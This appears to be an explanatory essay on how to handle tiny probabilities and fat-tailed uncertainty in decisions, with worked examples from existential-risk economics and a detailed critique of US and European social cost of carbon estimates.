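Monton (2019) argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. Someone who maximizes expected utility might give up almost everything for a St. Petersburg ticket, or hand over their savings to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward (a case known as Pascal's mugging). They would very probably end up poor for no benefit.

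A common defense of expected value is that gains and losses average out over many decisions. Monton replies, as Wilkinson describes it, that each of us lives only once. Someone who took ten one-in-a-billion bets every day for 80 years would have a 0.03% chance of ever winning. Wilkinson answers that the good of the world depends on many people's decisions. If a billion people each took one such bet independently, there would be a 63% chance of at least one win. This answer fails when the bets all depend on the same unlikely fact. The research in Wilkinson's example works only if the universe has the right structure, and if it doesn't, a billion donations will achieve nothing.

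Discounting small probabilities also requires deciding what counts as one outcome. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and ignoring all of them would mean giving no value to a 50% chance of ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties.

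The most serious objection to ignoring tiny probabilities is that a series of individually acceptable choices can lead to certain disaster. Suppose there are a million equally likely states of the world, and each choice saves one life in every state but kills two million people in one of them, a different one each time. Someone who ignores one-in-a-million chances accepts every choice. After a million choices, a million lives have been saved and two million lost in every state, so a net loss of a million lives is certain.

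Tarsney proves that, under very weak assumptions, any rule produces circular preferences if it always prefers some sure improvement to any sufficiently small shift in probability, however large the stakes. Cibinel (2023) similarly concludes that any precise version of discounting small probabilities either produces circular preferences or gives fanatical verdicts of its own.

### Stochastic dominance with background uncertainty

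Tarsney proposes a way to rank many long shots without settling this dispute. It relies on stochastic dominance, a principle that most theories of rational choice accept. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, an equal chance of 0, 1 or 2 dominates an equal chance of 0 or 1, because it is more likely to yield at least 1 (2/3 against 1/2) and at least 2 (1/3 against 0).

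If we count only the lives saved, neither charity in the opening example dominates the other, because A is more likely to save at least one life and B is more likely to save at least two. But if we care about the total value of the world, we should also include the value of everything our choice leaves unchanged, which we are very uncertain about. Let f(u) be the probability density of this background value at u.

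- A sure gain of v moves the whole distribution up by v. The chance that the total reaches u therefore rises by about v·f(u).
- A chance p of gaining V raises it by p times the probability that the background lies within V below u. If f barely changes over that distance, the increase is about pV·f(u).

At every u, the comparison is then between v and pV, so the option with the higher expected value dominates. This result requires the density to change slowly in the tails as well as near the center. With a normal background, the sure gain raises the chance of a total above u by more than the long shot does when u is sufficiently low, so the long shot cannot dominate.

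The table uses a Cauchy distribution for the background, which is bell-shaped with a tail index of 1 and has half of its probability within one "scale" of the center. The last column gives the smallest scale at which the long shot dominates saving one life for certain.

| Long shot | Scale needed |
|---|---|
| 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives | about 80 lives |
| 1-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives | about 700 million lives |
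| 1-in-10^100 chance of saving any number of lives | about 7 × 10^99 lives |

Uncertainty about the total value of the world is far greater than 80 lives, so the rule agrees with expected value in the first case. In the last case, no plausible uncertainty is wide enough to make one option dominate the other, so the rule permits either.

The second case depends on what we believe about the rest of the universe. Wilkinson reports Tarsney's argument that uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough to cover probabilities of one in a billion, and probably much smaller ones. This argument is weak for anyone who does not count distant lives, and there is little evidence about the shape of such a distribution.

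Wilkinson uses the same mathematics to defend fanaticism. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism is uncertain about life in the ancient Indus Valley. If they knew the valley's history, they might prefer the sure gain, whatever that history was. But while they are uncertain, stochastic dominance requires them to prefer the long shot. They therefore know that years of research would reverse their choice, whatever the research found.

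But people who accept fanaticism face a similar problem with two St. Petersburg gambles, since whatever result they learned for one, they would then prefer the other. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds that the general principle behind Wilkinson's argument is inconsistent with fanaticism, although a restricted version can still support it. These difficulties on both sides make Tarsney's intermediate position more attractive, which permits a range of attitudes toward extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite.

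### When the expected value does not exist

The Cauchy distribution has no expected value, because its gains average to plus infinity and its losses to minus infinity. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, illustrate the problem with the Pasadena game. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the payoff is

(−1)^(n−1) · 2^n / n

A player tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if this happens on toss 1, loses $2 if it happens on toss 2, wins $2.67 on toss 3, loses $4 on toss 4, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to 0.69. But the total depends on the order of the terms. Taking two gains for every loss gives 1.04, and taking one gain for every two losses gives 0.35. Other orders can give any total. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the game has no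 expected value.

Adding $1 to every payoff of a game with no expected value clearly makes the game better. Stochastic dominance ranks the new game higher, but neither has an expected value to compare.

A policy estimate has the same defect if the policy might prevent or cause a vast harm and both tails have an index of 1 or less. More simulation runs do not help, because the average of a million draws from a Cauchy distribution is just as spread out as a single draw. The analyst should therefore check the gains and losses separately before combining them.

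### Correcting for a flawed argument

A very small calculated probability is often less reliable than the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the case in which the argument is sound from the case in which it is flawed:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety study calculates a risk of one in a billion. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the study is flawed, and a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster if it is, the total is

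0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

This is one in ten million, a hundred times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation would make almost no difference, since the total would fall by only 1% even if the study had found a risk of one in a trillion. A second, independent argument for safety would help more, because both arguments would have to be flawed.

The hardest number to choose is how large the risk would be if the study were flawed. If it is one in a million, the total risk is two in a billion, and if it is one in a hundred, the total is one in 100,000. The correction therefore describes the uncertainty about the risk better, but it doesn't give a precise new estimate.

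Correcting for the chance that an argument is wrong also doesn't automatically favor caution. If a study estimates the risk from an experiment, canceling the experiment removes the entire risk. If it estimates the risk from a natural hazard, the extra probability matters only to the extent that a policy can reduce it. For an optimistic claim, the correction usually lowers the probability. If a charity claims a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and there is a 90% chance that its argument is worthless, the corrected chance is about 0.1%.

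### Correcting for selection

Estimates can also be too high because of how people choose among them. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the option with the highest estimated value tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if every individual estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to have a large positive error. If a donor compares 100 equally good projects, and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the best-looking project will typically appear about 300 times as good as it is.

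Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior distribution for the value of such projects. If the prior is normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of τ, and the estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of σ, the corrected value is

estimate × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

With τ = 1 and σ = 10, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to about 10. Every estimate with the same error shrinks by the same proportion, however high it is.

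A fat-tailed prior gives a very different answer. For a prior with tail index α and the same normal error, the corrected value of a very high estimate is approximately

estimate − (α + 1)σ² / estimate

If α = 1.5, adjusting an estimate of 1,000 for the prior leaves it above 999. Projects worth 1,000 are rare under this prior, but an error of nearly 1,000 is far rarer when errors have a standard deviation of 10.

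This offers no reassurance about speculative projects, because their estimates are usually wrong by a factor rather than a fixed amount. If the typical error is a factor of ten and α is again 1.5, the corrected expected value is about 1/200 of a high estimate, so an estimate of a million lives becomes about 5,000. The analyst therefore needs evidence about both the spread of true values and the size of the errors. Past forecasts can sometimes show how large the errors are.

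### Calculations for existential risk

Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023) compares the expected value, including far-future effects, of two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programs would provide about 10,000 healthy life-years. Work on humanity's long-term survival would raise the probability of survival by 2 × 10^(−14). In each later year, there is a probability r that some other event, such as a catastrophe that ends civilization, eliminates the difference this work made.

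If civilization stays at its present size and provides about 6 billion healthy life-years a year, the expected gain from the second option is

2 × 10^(−14) × 6 billion / r

With r at 1 in 1,000, this is 0.12 life-years. It exceeds 10,000 life-years only if r is below about 1.2 in 100 million. In the second version of the model, where civilization spreads through space and its yearly value grows with the cube of time, work on survival is better if r is below about 1.35 in 10,000.

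The second version is very sensitive to r, because the gain grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/r. If r is 1 in 100,000, the gain is more than 300 million life-years. An analyst who gives that scenario a probability of 1 in 1,000 still gets an expected gain of more than 300,000 life-years, thirty times the benefit of the health programs. Tarsney concludes that the case for prioritizing the far future is robust for someone who maximizes expected value, but may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs.

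With a Cauchy background, one option in this choice stochastically dominates the other only if the scale is at least about 4 × 10^17 healthy life-years, equal to some 60 million years of civilization at its present size. Uncertainty about human history is far too small. Uncertainty about life on other planets might be large enough, so the answer depends on unsettled questions in astronomy.

Other calculations do not need astronomical stakes. Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In a simple one-year version of the problem, the best share of income to spend on reducing a risk of death is

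effectiveness × risk × value of a life in years of income

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. If a life is worth $10 million and income per person is $90,000, the last term is 111. With a 1% risk, the best share of income to spend is 1.1% if effectiveness is 0.01 and 11% if it is 0.1. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even without counting future generations. The main weakness is that there is almost no evidence for the effectiveness term.

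A society that faces several such risks cannot assess them one at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, compare w, the share of consumption society would permanently give up to remove a risk, with τ, the share that removing it would cost. With η = 2, the best set of risks to remove is the one with the highest value of

(1 + sum of w/(1 − w)) × product of (1 − τ)

Doing nothing scores 1. Suppose the first risk has w = 50% and τ = 10%, and the second has w = 20% and τ = 15%. Removing only the first scores 1.80, removing only the second scores 1.06, and removing both scores 1.72. Either program on its own is worth its cost, but society should pay only for the first. Once the first risk is gone, people can expect to be richer in the future, so they gain proportionally less from removing the second.

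## Reading official estimates for what they leave out

The US government has published three main sets of estimates of the social cost of carbon. An interagency group produced the first two, in 2010 and 2013, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) produced the third in 2023. The table gives their values for a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, with the discount rate in brackets.

| Year of estimate | Low | Central | High | 95th percentile |
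|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $7 (5%) | $26 (3%) | $42 (2.5%) | $81 (3%) |
| 2013 | $12 (5%) | $43 (3%) | $64 (2.5%) | $128 (3%) |
| 2023 | $120 (2.5%) | $190 (2%) | $340 (1.5%) | not used |

The first two rows are in 2007 dollars and the third is in 2020 dollars. Converting the first two to 2020 dollars would raise them by about a fifth. The low, central and high values in each row are averages at different discount rates, so the gap between them does not show how uncertain the damage is. In 2025 the government told its agencies to stop valuing emissions in dollars.

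### One average from three models

The federal government began regularly estimating the cost of carbon dioxide emissions after a lawsuit. In 2008 an appeals court sent back a fuel economy rule because the Department of Transportation had assigned no value to reducing those emissions. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) quotes the court's finding that the value, though uncertain, was "certainly not zero".

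For its *Technical Support Document* (2010), the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon ran the DICE, FUND and PAGE models with the same five scenarios for population, income and emissions. It drew climate sensitivity from Roe and Baker's distribution, cut off at 10°C, which removes the fat tail. It then combined 150,000 results for each discount rate, giving each model and scenario equal weight.

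The three models behind this average disagree sharply. For emissions in 2010 at a 3% discount rate, the mean across the five scenarios is $28 in DICE, $30 in PAGE and $6 in FUND. At 5%, FUND's mean is −$1.40, which means that an extra ton does slightly more good than harm in that model.

The group dealt with several other uncertainties by publishing more than one number. It included the 2.5% rate partly because future interest rates are uncertain, and the 5% rate because damage might be greatest when people are rich. It used the 95th percentile as a substitute for aversion to extreme losses, but a weak one, since nothing connects the 95th percentile, rather than the 90th or the 99th, to a particular degree of risk aversion. On catastrophes, the group cited the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus and left it to further research.

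The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013) kept the method and updated the models. One repair to FUND shows how an implausible tail can distort an official average. The old version let savings on heating grow without limit as the planet warmed, and capping them explains a significant part of the increase in FUND's mean. The old version also calculated crop losses by dividing one normally distributed variable by another, which produces extreme values whenever the second is close to zero. The new version draws the ratio directly.

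The update also published percentiles for each model. These are for 2020 emissions in one of the five scenarios, at a 2.5% rate:

| Model | 1st percentile | Median | Mean | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAGE | $6 | $58 | $129 | $515 | $991 |
| DICE | $25 | $64 | $72 | $139 | $161 |
| FUND | −$14 | $31 | $39 | $107 | $157 |

PAGE has a lower median than DICE but a much higher mean. Across all five scenarios, it accounts for just over half of the combined average at this rate, mostly because of its upper tail. PAGE's inputs have maximum values, so that tail is thin by the formal tests, but it still affects the official figure more than the choice between the other two models does.

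### Four modules

In 2017 a committee of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended replacing the three models with four separate modules: population, income and emissions; climate; damages; and discounting. Specialists could then review and update each module on its own. The committee also asked for discount rates that depend on growth and for probability distributions for growth.

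The first Trump administration disbanded the interagency group two months later. Federal agencies then counted only damage within the United States and used discount rates of 3% and 7%. At 7%, $100 of damage a century from now is worth 12 cents today. In 2021 the Biden administration restored the earlier global values, adjusted for inflation, which gave $51 per metric ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at a 3% rate.

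EPA's 2023 estimate was the first to follow the committee's design:

1. Draw a path to 2300 for population, income and emissions. The distributions combine a statistical model of growth with the judgments of experts, who also allowed for future climate policy.
2. Calculate warming with a simple climate model, using one of 2,237 sets of parameters consistent with the IPCC's 2021 assessment.
3. Calculate damage with one of three modules. DSCIM estimates it for small regions and GIVE for countries, both sector by sector. The third uses a single curve fitted to earlier studies.
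4. Discount the damage at a rate linked to growth on the same path.

EPA ran this 10,000 times for each combination of damage module and discount rate, then averaged the three modules with equal weight.

About half of the increase from $51 to $190 comes from the discount rate. With the older models, lowering the constant rate from 3% to 2% raises the estimate from $51 to $121. The new discounting method, growth paths, climate model and damage modules together account for the remaining $69.

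At a 2% rate, the three modules give $233, $219 and $238 for a ton emitted in 2030. Comparing the parts of the two modules that work sector by sector makes this agreement less reassuring.

| Damage from a ton emitted in 2030 | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Labor productivity | $47 | not included |
| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |

The two modules reach similar totals for different reasons. Adding the higher figure from each row gives $342, while adding the lower one, with labor at zero, gives $106. EPA argues that the modules' weights matter little because the results vary only modestly between modules. The weights do have little effect on the total, but the similar totals understate how much researchers disagree about the damage.

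The health figures also depend on the dollar value placed on deaths. The modules value a small reduction in the risk of death in proportion to national income, starting from about $10 million per statistical life in the United States. EPA does this because cost-benefit analysis measures what people would pay, and people with less money can pay less. In one study the agency cites, using the same global average value everywhere raises mortality damages from $15–$65 per ton to $46–$144.

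In the study that introduced GIVE, individual runs have a mean of $185 at a 2% discount rate, with 5% of runs below $44 and 5% above $413. This range covers the uncertainties inside one model, but not the difference between that model and another or any damage that the model leaves out.

### What the estimate counts as zero

When no usable estimate of a type of damage exists, the calculation leaves it out, which has the same effect as assuming that the damage is zero. Howard (2014) wrote *Omitted Damages* for a project run by three groups that favor stronger climate policy. The report lists many such gaps in the 2013 models, including wildfires, ocean acidification, mass migration, violent conflict and lower labor productivity. Howard still wanted agencies to use the official figures, arguing that counting some of the damage is better than counting none.

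By 2023 DSCIM had added labor productivity, but most of the listed effects were still missing. EPA's estimate leaves out most effects of changes in rainfall, damage from extreme weather, and losses that spread between countries through trade, migration or conflict. It also leaves out interactions between sectors, such as farms and power stations competing for scarcer water. The agency attributes these omissions mainly to a lack of data and global damage functions. It accepts that including some of the missing effects could lower the estimate, but expects that the estimate is too low overall.

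A few studies show how large individual omissions might be. Methane helps form ozone, which causes respiratory deaths. Counting those deaths in the United States alone would add about $320 to the estimated harm from a ton of methane emitted in 2030, or 13% of EPA's central value of $2,400. Updated figures for species loss raised one estimate from FUND by about 20%. These percentages come from different models, so a reader cannot simply add them.

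*Tipping points.* The climate module indirectly includes the warming from some large-scale changes, such as the loss of Arctic sea ice, and the sea-level models include melting ice sheets. The module leaves out methane from the ocean floor, and may not fully capture thawing permafrost or the dieback of the Amazon. EPA cites the average increase of 24.5% that Dietz and colleagues found for eight tipping points, but did not add it. (The agency gives 132% as the 75th percentile of that increase, a level that only one run in 200 exceeds.)

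*Ambiguity.* EPA based many of its probabilities on expert judgment and weighted its three damage modules equally. Its central estimate treats the probabilities and weights as correct, with no adjustment for doubt about the probabilities. The equal weights are a convention, since no evidence shows the modules are equally likely to be right.

*Aversion to risk.* The estimate includes some risk aversion, because linking the discount rate to growth gives more weight to damage in poor futures. But at the 2% rate, η is only 1.24. Someone with that value would consider an even chance of $50,000 or $150,000 a year equal to a certain $84,000. At DSICE's benchmark risk aversion, the equivalent is $54,000. EPA considered but rejected Epstein-Zin preferences because they are new to the field, are hard to compute and require assumptions on which economists disagree.

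EPA concludes that its low η probably makes the estimate too low. This does not follow in general, since in DSICE greater risk aversion raises the social cost of carbon under tipping risk but often lowers it under growth risk. EPA's calculation includes much growth uncertainty and hardly any tipping risk, so more risk aversion could raise or lower the estimate until the missing catastrophes are added to the model.

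### Hansen's criticism of the modules

In the lecture slides *Beyond Risk*, Hansen (2026) shows the four modules as a one-way chain from the economy to discounting and asks, "Integrated science?" The slides do not develop the objection, but they present an alternative, the model by Barnett and colleagues, in which a planner doubts several parts of the calculation at once.

The modular chain has two weaknesses by comparison. First, damage does not feed back into later growth or emissions. The National Academies committee also recognized this gap and left closing it as a longer-term goal. Second, uncertainties about different modules can reinforce one another, as they do in the model by Barnett and colleagues, so an agency that tested each module separately would understate their combined effect.

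EPA's version is more connected than it looks in the diagram. The agency calculates the discount rate from the same growth path used earlier in each run, after subtracting climate damage from consumption. The modules also contain far more evidence on deaths and crops than would fit in a model small enough to solve for the best policy under ambiguity. Hansen's criticism is therefore a good reason to test how distrusting several modules at once would affect the estimate, but a weaker reason to give up the modular design.

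### Why some later estimates are higher

Two studies from 2024 illustrate how much the structure of the model matters. Frances Moore and colleagues collected 1,823 estimates of the social cost of carbon from 147 papers and surveyed the papers' authors. These experts thought the literature paid too little attention to features such as lasting damage to growth, tipping points and aversion to ambiguity. Moore's team trained a statistical model to predict how an estimate changes with such features, then used it to build a distribution that matched the experts' views. Its mean for 2020 emissions is $283 a ton, about 50% above the EPA's central value.

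The result covers more kinds of model than EPA's three modules do. But it relies on the judgment of the experts who write these papers, and on published models with little evidence behind the added features. It shows what EPA's estimate might become if the experts are right about the gaps, but it provides no new measurements of the damage.

Most earlier studies of climate damage compare countries in unusually hot and unusually cool years, which removes anything that affects all countries at once. Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig instead used changes in global temperature, which are more closely connected with extreme weather. In the first version of their paper, they estimated that 1°C of global warming lowers world output by 12% and that the social cost of carbon is $1,056 a ton.

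This estimate is more than five times EPA's figure, mainly because the damage per degree is much larger. The method captures worldwide effects that country comparisons miss, but it relies on a single global temperature record and a few dozen years of usable economic data. In such a short series, the effects of temperature are hard to separate from those of other worldwide events, such as oil shocks and financial crises. The calculation also assumes that permanent warming has effects like those of temporary warm spells. The estimate is good evidence that the range of plausible damage extends well above the estimates from EPA's three modules, but weaker evidence for a central value above $1,000.

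### US practice since 2025

On January 20, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14154, which gave agencies several directives on using these estimates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025). The order also disbanded the interagency group again and withdrew its documents. Nine days later, the Department of Transportation barred its staff from using social cost of carbon estimates, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOT Halts Use of Social Cost of Carbon*.

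On May 5, Jeffrey Clark, then acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued instructions for the whole government. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025), he told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then to do the minimum. Where court rulings require an agency to count tons of emissions, he told it not to convert them into dollars. His reason was that "the uncertainties in performing monetized impacts quantifications are too great." He expected cases that still need a dollar value to be "few to none". For those, he referred agencies to guidance from 2003 and limited the analysis to domestic effects unless the law requires more. The White House still listed the memo in July 2026.

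Clark lists eight uncertainties, including future growth, population, technology, discount rates, and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. EPA's 2023 calculation had already used probability distributions for growth and population, and three discount rates. Clark worries that highly uncertain dollar figures would mislead the public when shown beside more certain costs. That concern supports showing a range or reporting climate benefits separately, but not leaving them out of the total, because omitting a value from a cost-benefit total counts it as zero.

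Suppose a rule costs $100 million and prevents a million tons of emissions. If each ton does $190 of harm, the rule's net benefit is $90 million, but if the analysis leaves out that harm, the rule appears to lose $100 million. Doubt about the $190 figure should lower it only in proportion to the doubt. Someone who saw a 90% chance that emissions do no harm and a 10% chance that they do $190 of harm a ton would still get an expected value of $19 a ton.

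The value also stays above zero when the analysis is restricted to the United States. A separate model that EPA used in 2023 gives $37 a ton for 2030 emissions, counting only some of the damage within the 48 contiguous states. Michael Greenstone, an economist who helped introduce the social cost of carbon into federal policy, told Friedman that the memo would put "feelings, not facts" in charge.

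The repeal of the endangerment finding is a separate decision with different reasoning. In that 2009 finding, EPA had concluded that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which is the legal basis for regulating them under the Clean Air Act. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program traces how the case for repeal changed:

- *The proposal, August 2025.* The agency argued that it lacked legal authority, and also that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. The scientific argument relied on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had recruited. A federal court later ruled that the department had broken the law on open meetings, public records and balanced membership.
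- *The final rule, February 18, 2026.* The agency gave three grounds. The act does not cover pollutants without direct local or regional effects, emissions from new US vehicles are too small to endanger health or welfare, and regulating them is costly and futile.

The official reason for assigning no dollar value to emissions is scientific uncertainty, but that is not among the three grounds for the repeal in the final rule. The repeal's immediate effect was to end greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. It did not set a social cost of carbon, at zero or any other level. States, cities and environmental groups have challenged it in court. If the courts accept the agency's narrow reading of the act, later administrations could not use the act to regulate greenhouse gases, whatever value they put on a ton of emissions.

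### Britain, France and Germany

Some governments start from an emissions target instead of estimating damage. They estimate the cost of the most expensive cut needed to meet the target and use it as the carbon value for all public projects, so that officials choose the cheapest ways to get there. Britain has done this since 2009. Its 2021 values, in 2020 prices, start at £241 a ton for 2020 and rise to £378 for 2050, with a range of 50% either way. A French commission in 2019 recommended €250 for 2030 and €775 for 2050, based on the goal of net-zero emissions.

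Target-based carbon values contain no damage function, so they have no omitted damages in EPA's sense. The judgment about catastrophe is made in choosing the target. The remaining uncertainty is about technology. If carbon removal becomes cheaper, the carbon value falls, even though each ton emitted does as much harm as before. Target-based values cannot show whether the target is worth its cost, and EPA warns that they can help compare ways of meeting a target but cannot replace damage estimates in a cost-benefit analysis.

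Germany's Federal Environment Agency does estimate damage, and it publishes two values to reflect the ethical disagreement about discounting. For emissions in 2024, it recommends about €300 a ton if welfare counts 1% less for each year of delay, and about €880 if all generations count equally. Unlike EPA's values, both give more weight to losses in poorer countries.

National discount schedules differ in how they treat uncertainty about growth. In the 2022 edition of Britain's Green Book, the Treasury's guide to appraising public projects, the rate falls in steps:

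| Years from now | Rate for each year |
|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% |
| 126–200 | 2.0% |
| 201–300 | 1.5% |
| Over 300 | 1.0% |

Under this schedule, £100 in 200 years is worth 62 pence today, compared with 10 pence at a constant 3.5%. The declining rate has little effect on British carbon values, however, because the target sets the value of each ton, which is discounted only from the year of emission to the present.

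In 2013, a French commission recommended a discount rate that depends partly on how a project's benefits vary with the economy. The safe rate falls from 2.5% to 1.5% in the long run, while the risk premium rises from 2% to 3%. The total therefore stays at 4.5% for benefits that move in proportion to national income and declines only for safer ones. This matches the theoretical result that uncertain growth lowers the rate for a safe benefit but not for damage with a climate beta of 1.

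### A checklist

1. *What does the number measure?* It may be the damage from a ton or the cost of meeting a target, and it may cover the whole world or one country.
2. *What are the units?* Check the year of emission, the year of the prices, and whether the ton is carbon or carbon dioxide.
3. *What does the range show?* EPA's $120 to $340 comes from three discount rates, while the $44 to $413 from GIVE comes from uncertain inputs at one rate.
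4. *How much of the difference from another estimate is discounting?* Compare the two at the same rate first, and check whether each rate depends on growth.
5. *Which damages supply the total, and which count as zero?* Similar totals can hide disagreement about every component.
6. *How much comes from the tail?* Compare the mean with the median, and look for upper limits on climate sensitivity and damage.
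7. *Who chose the weights?* Find the result for each model separately, and see how far the average moves if the most pessimistic one is right.
8. *Would a different value change the decision?* A rule that costs $30 per ton avoided passes at $51 and at $190, so the dispute between those figures does not matter for it. A rule that costs $100 passes only at the second.
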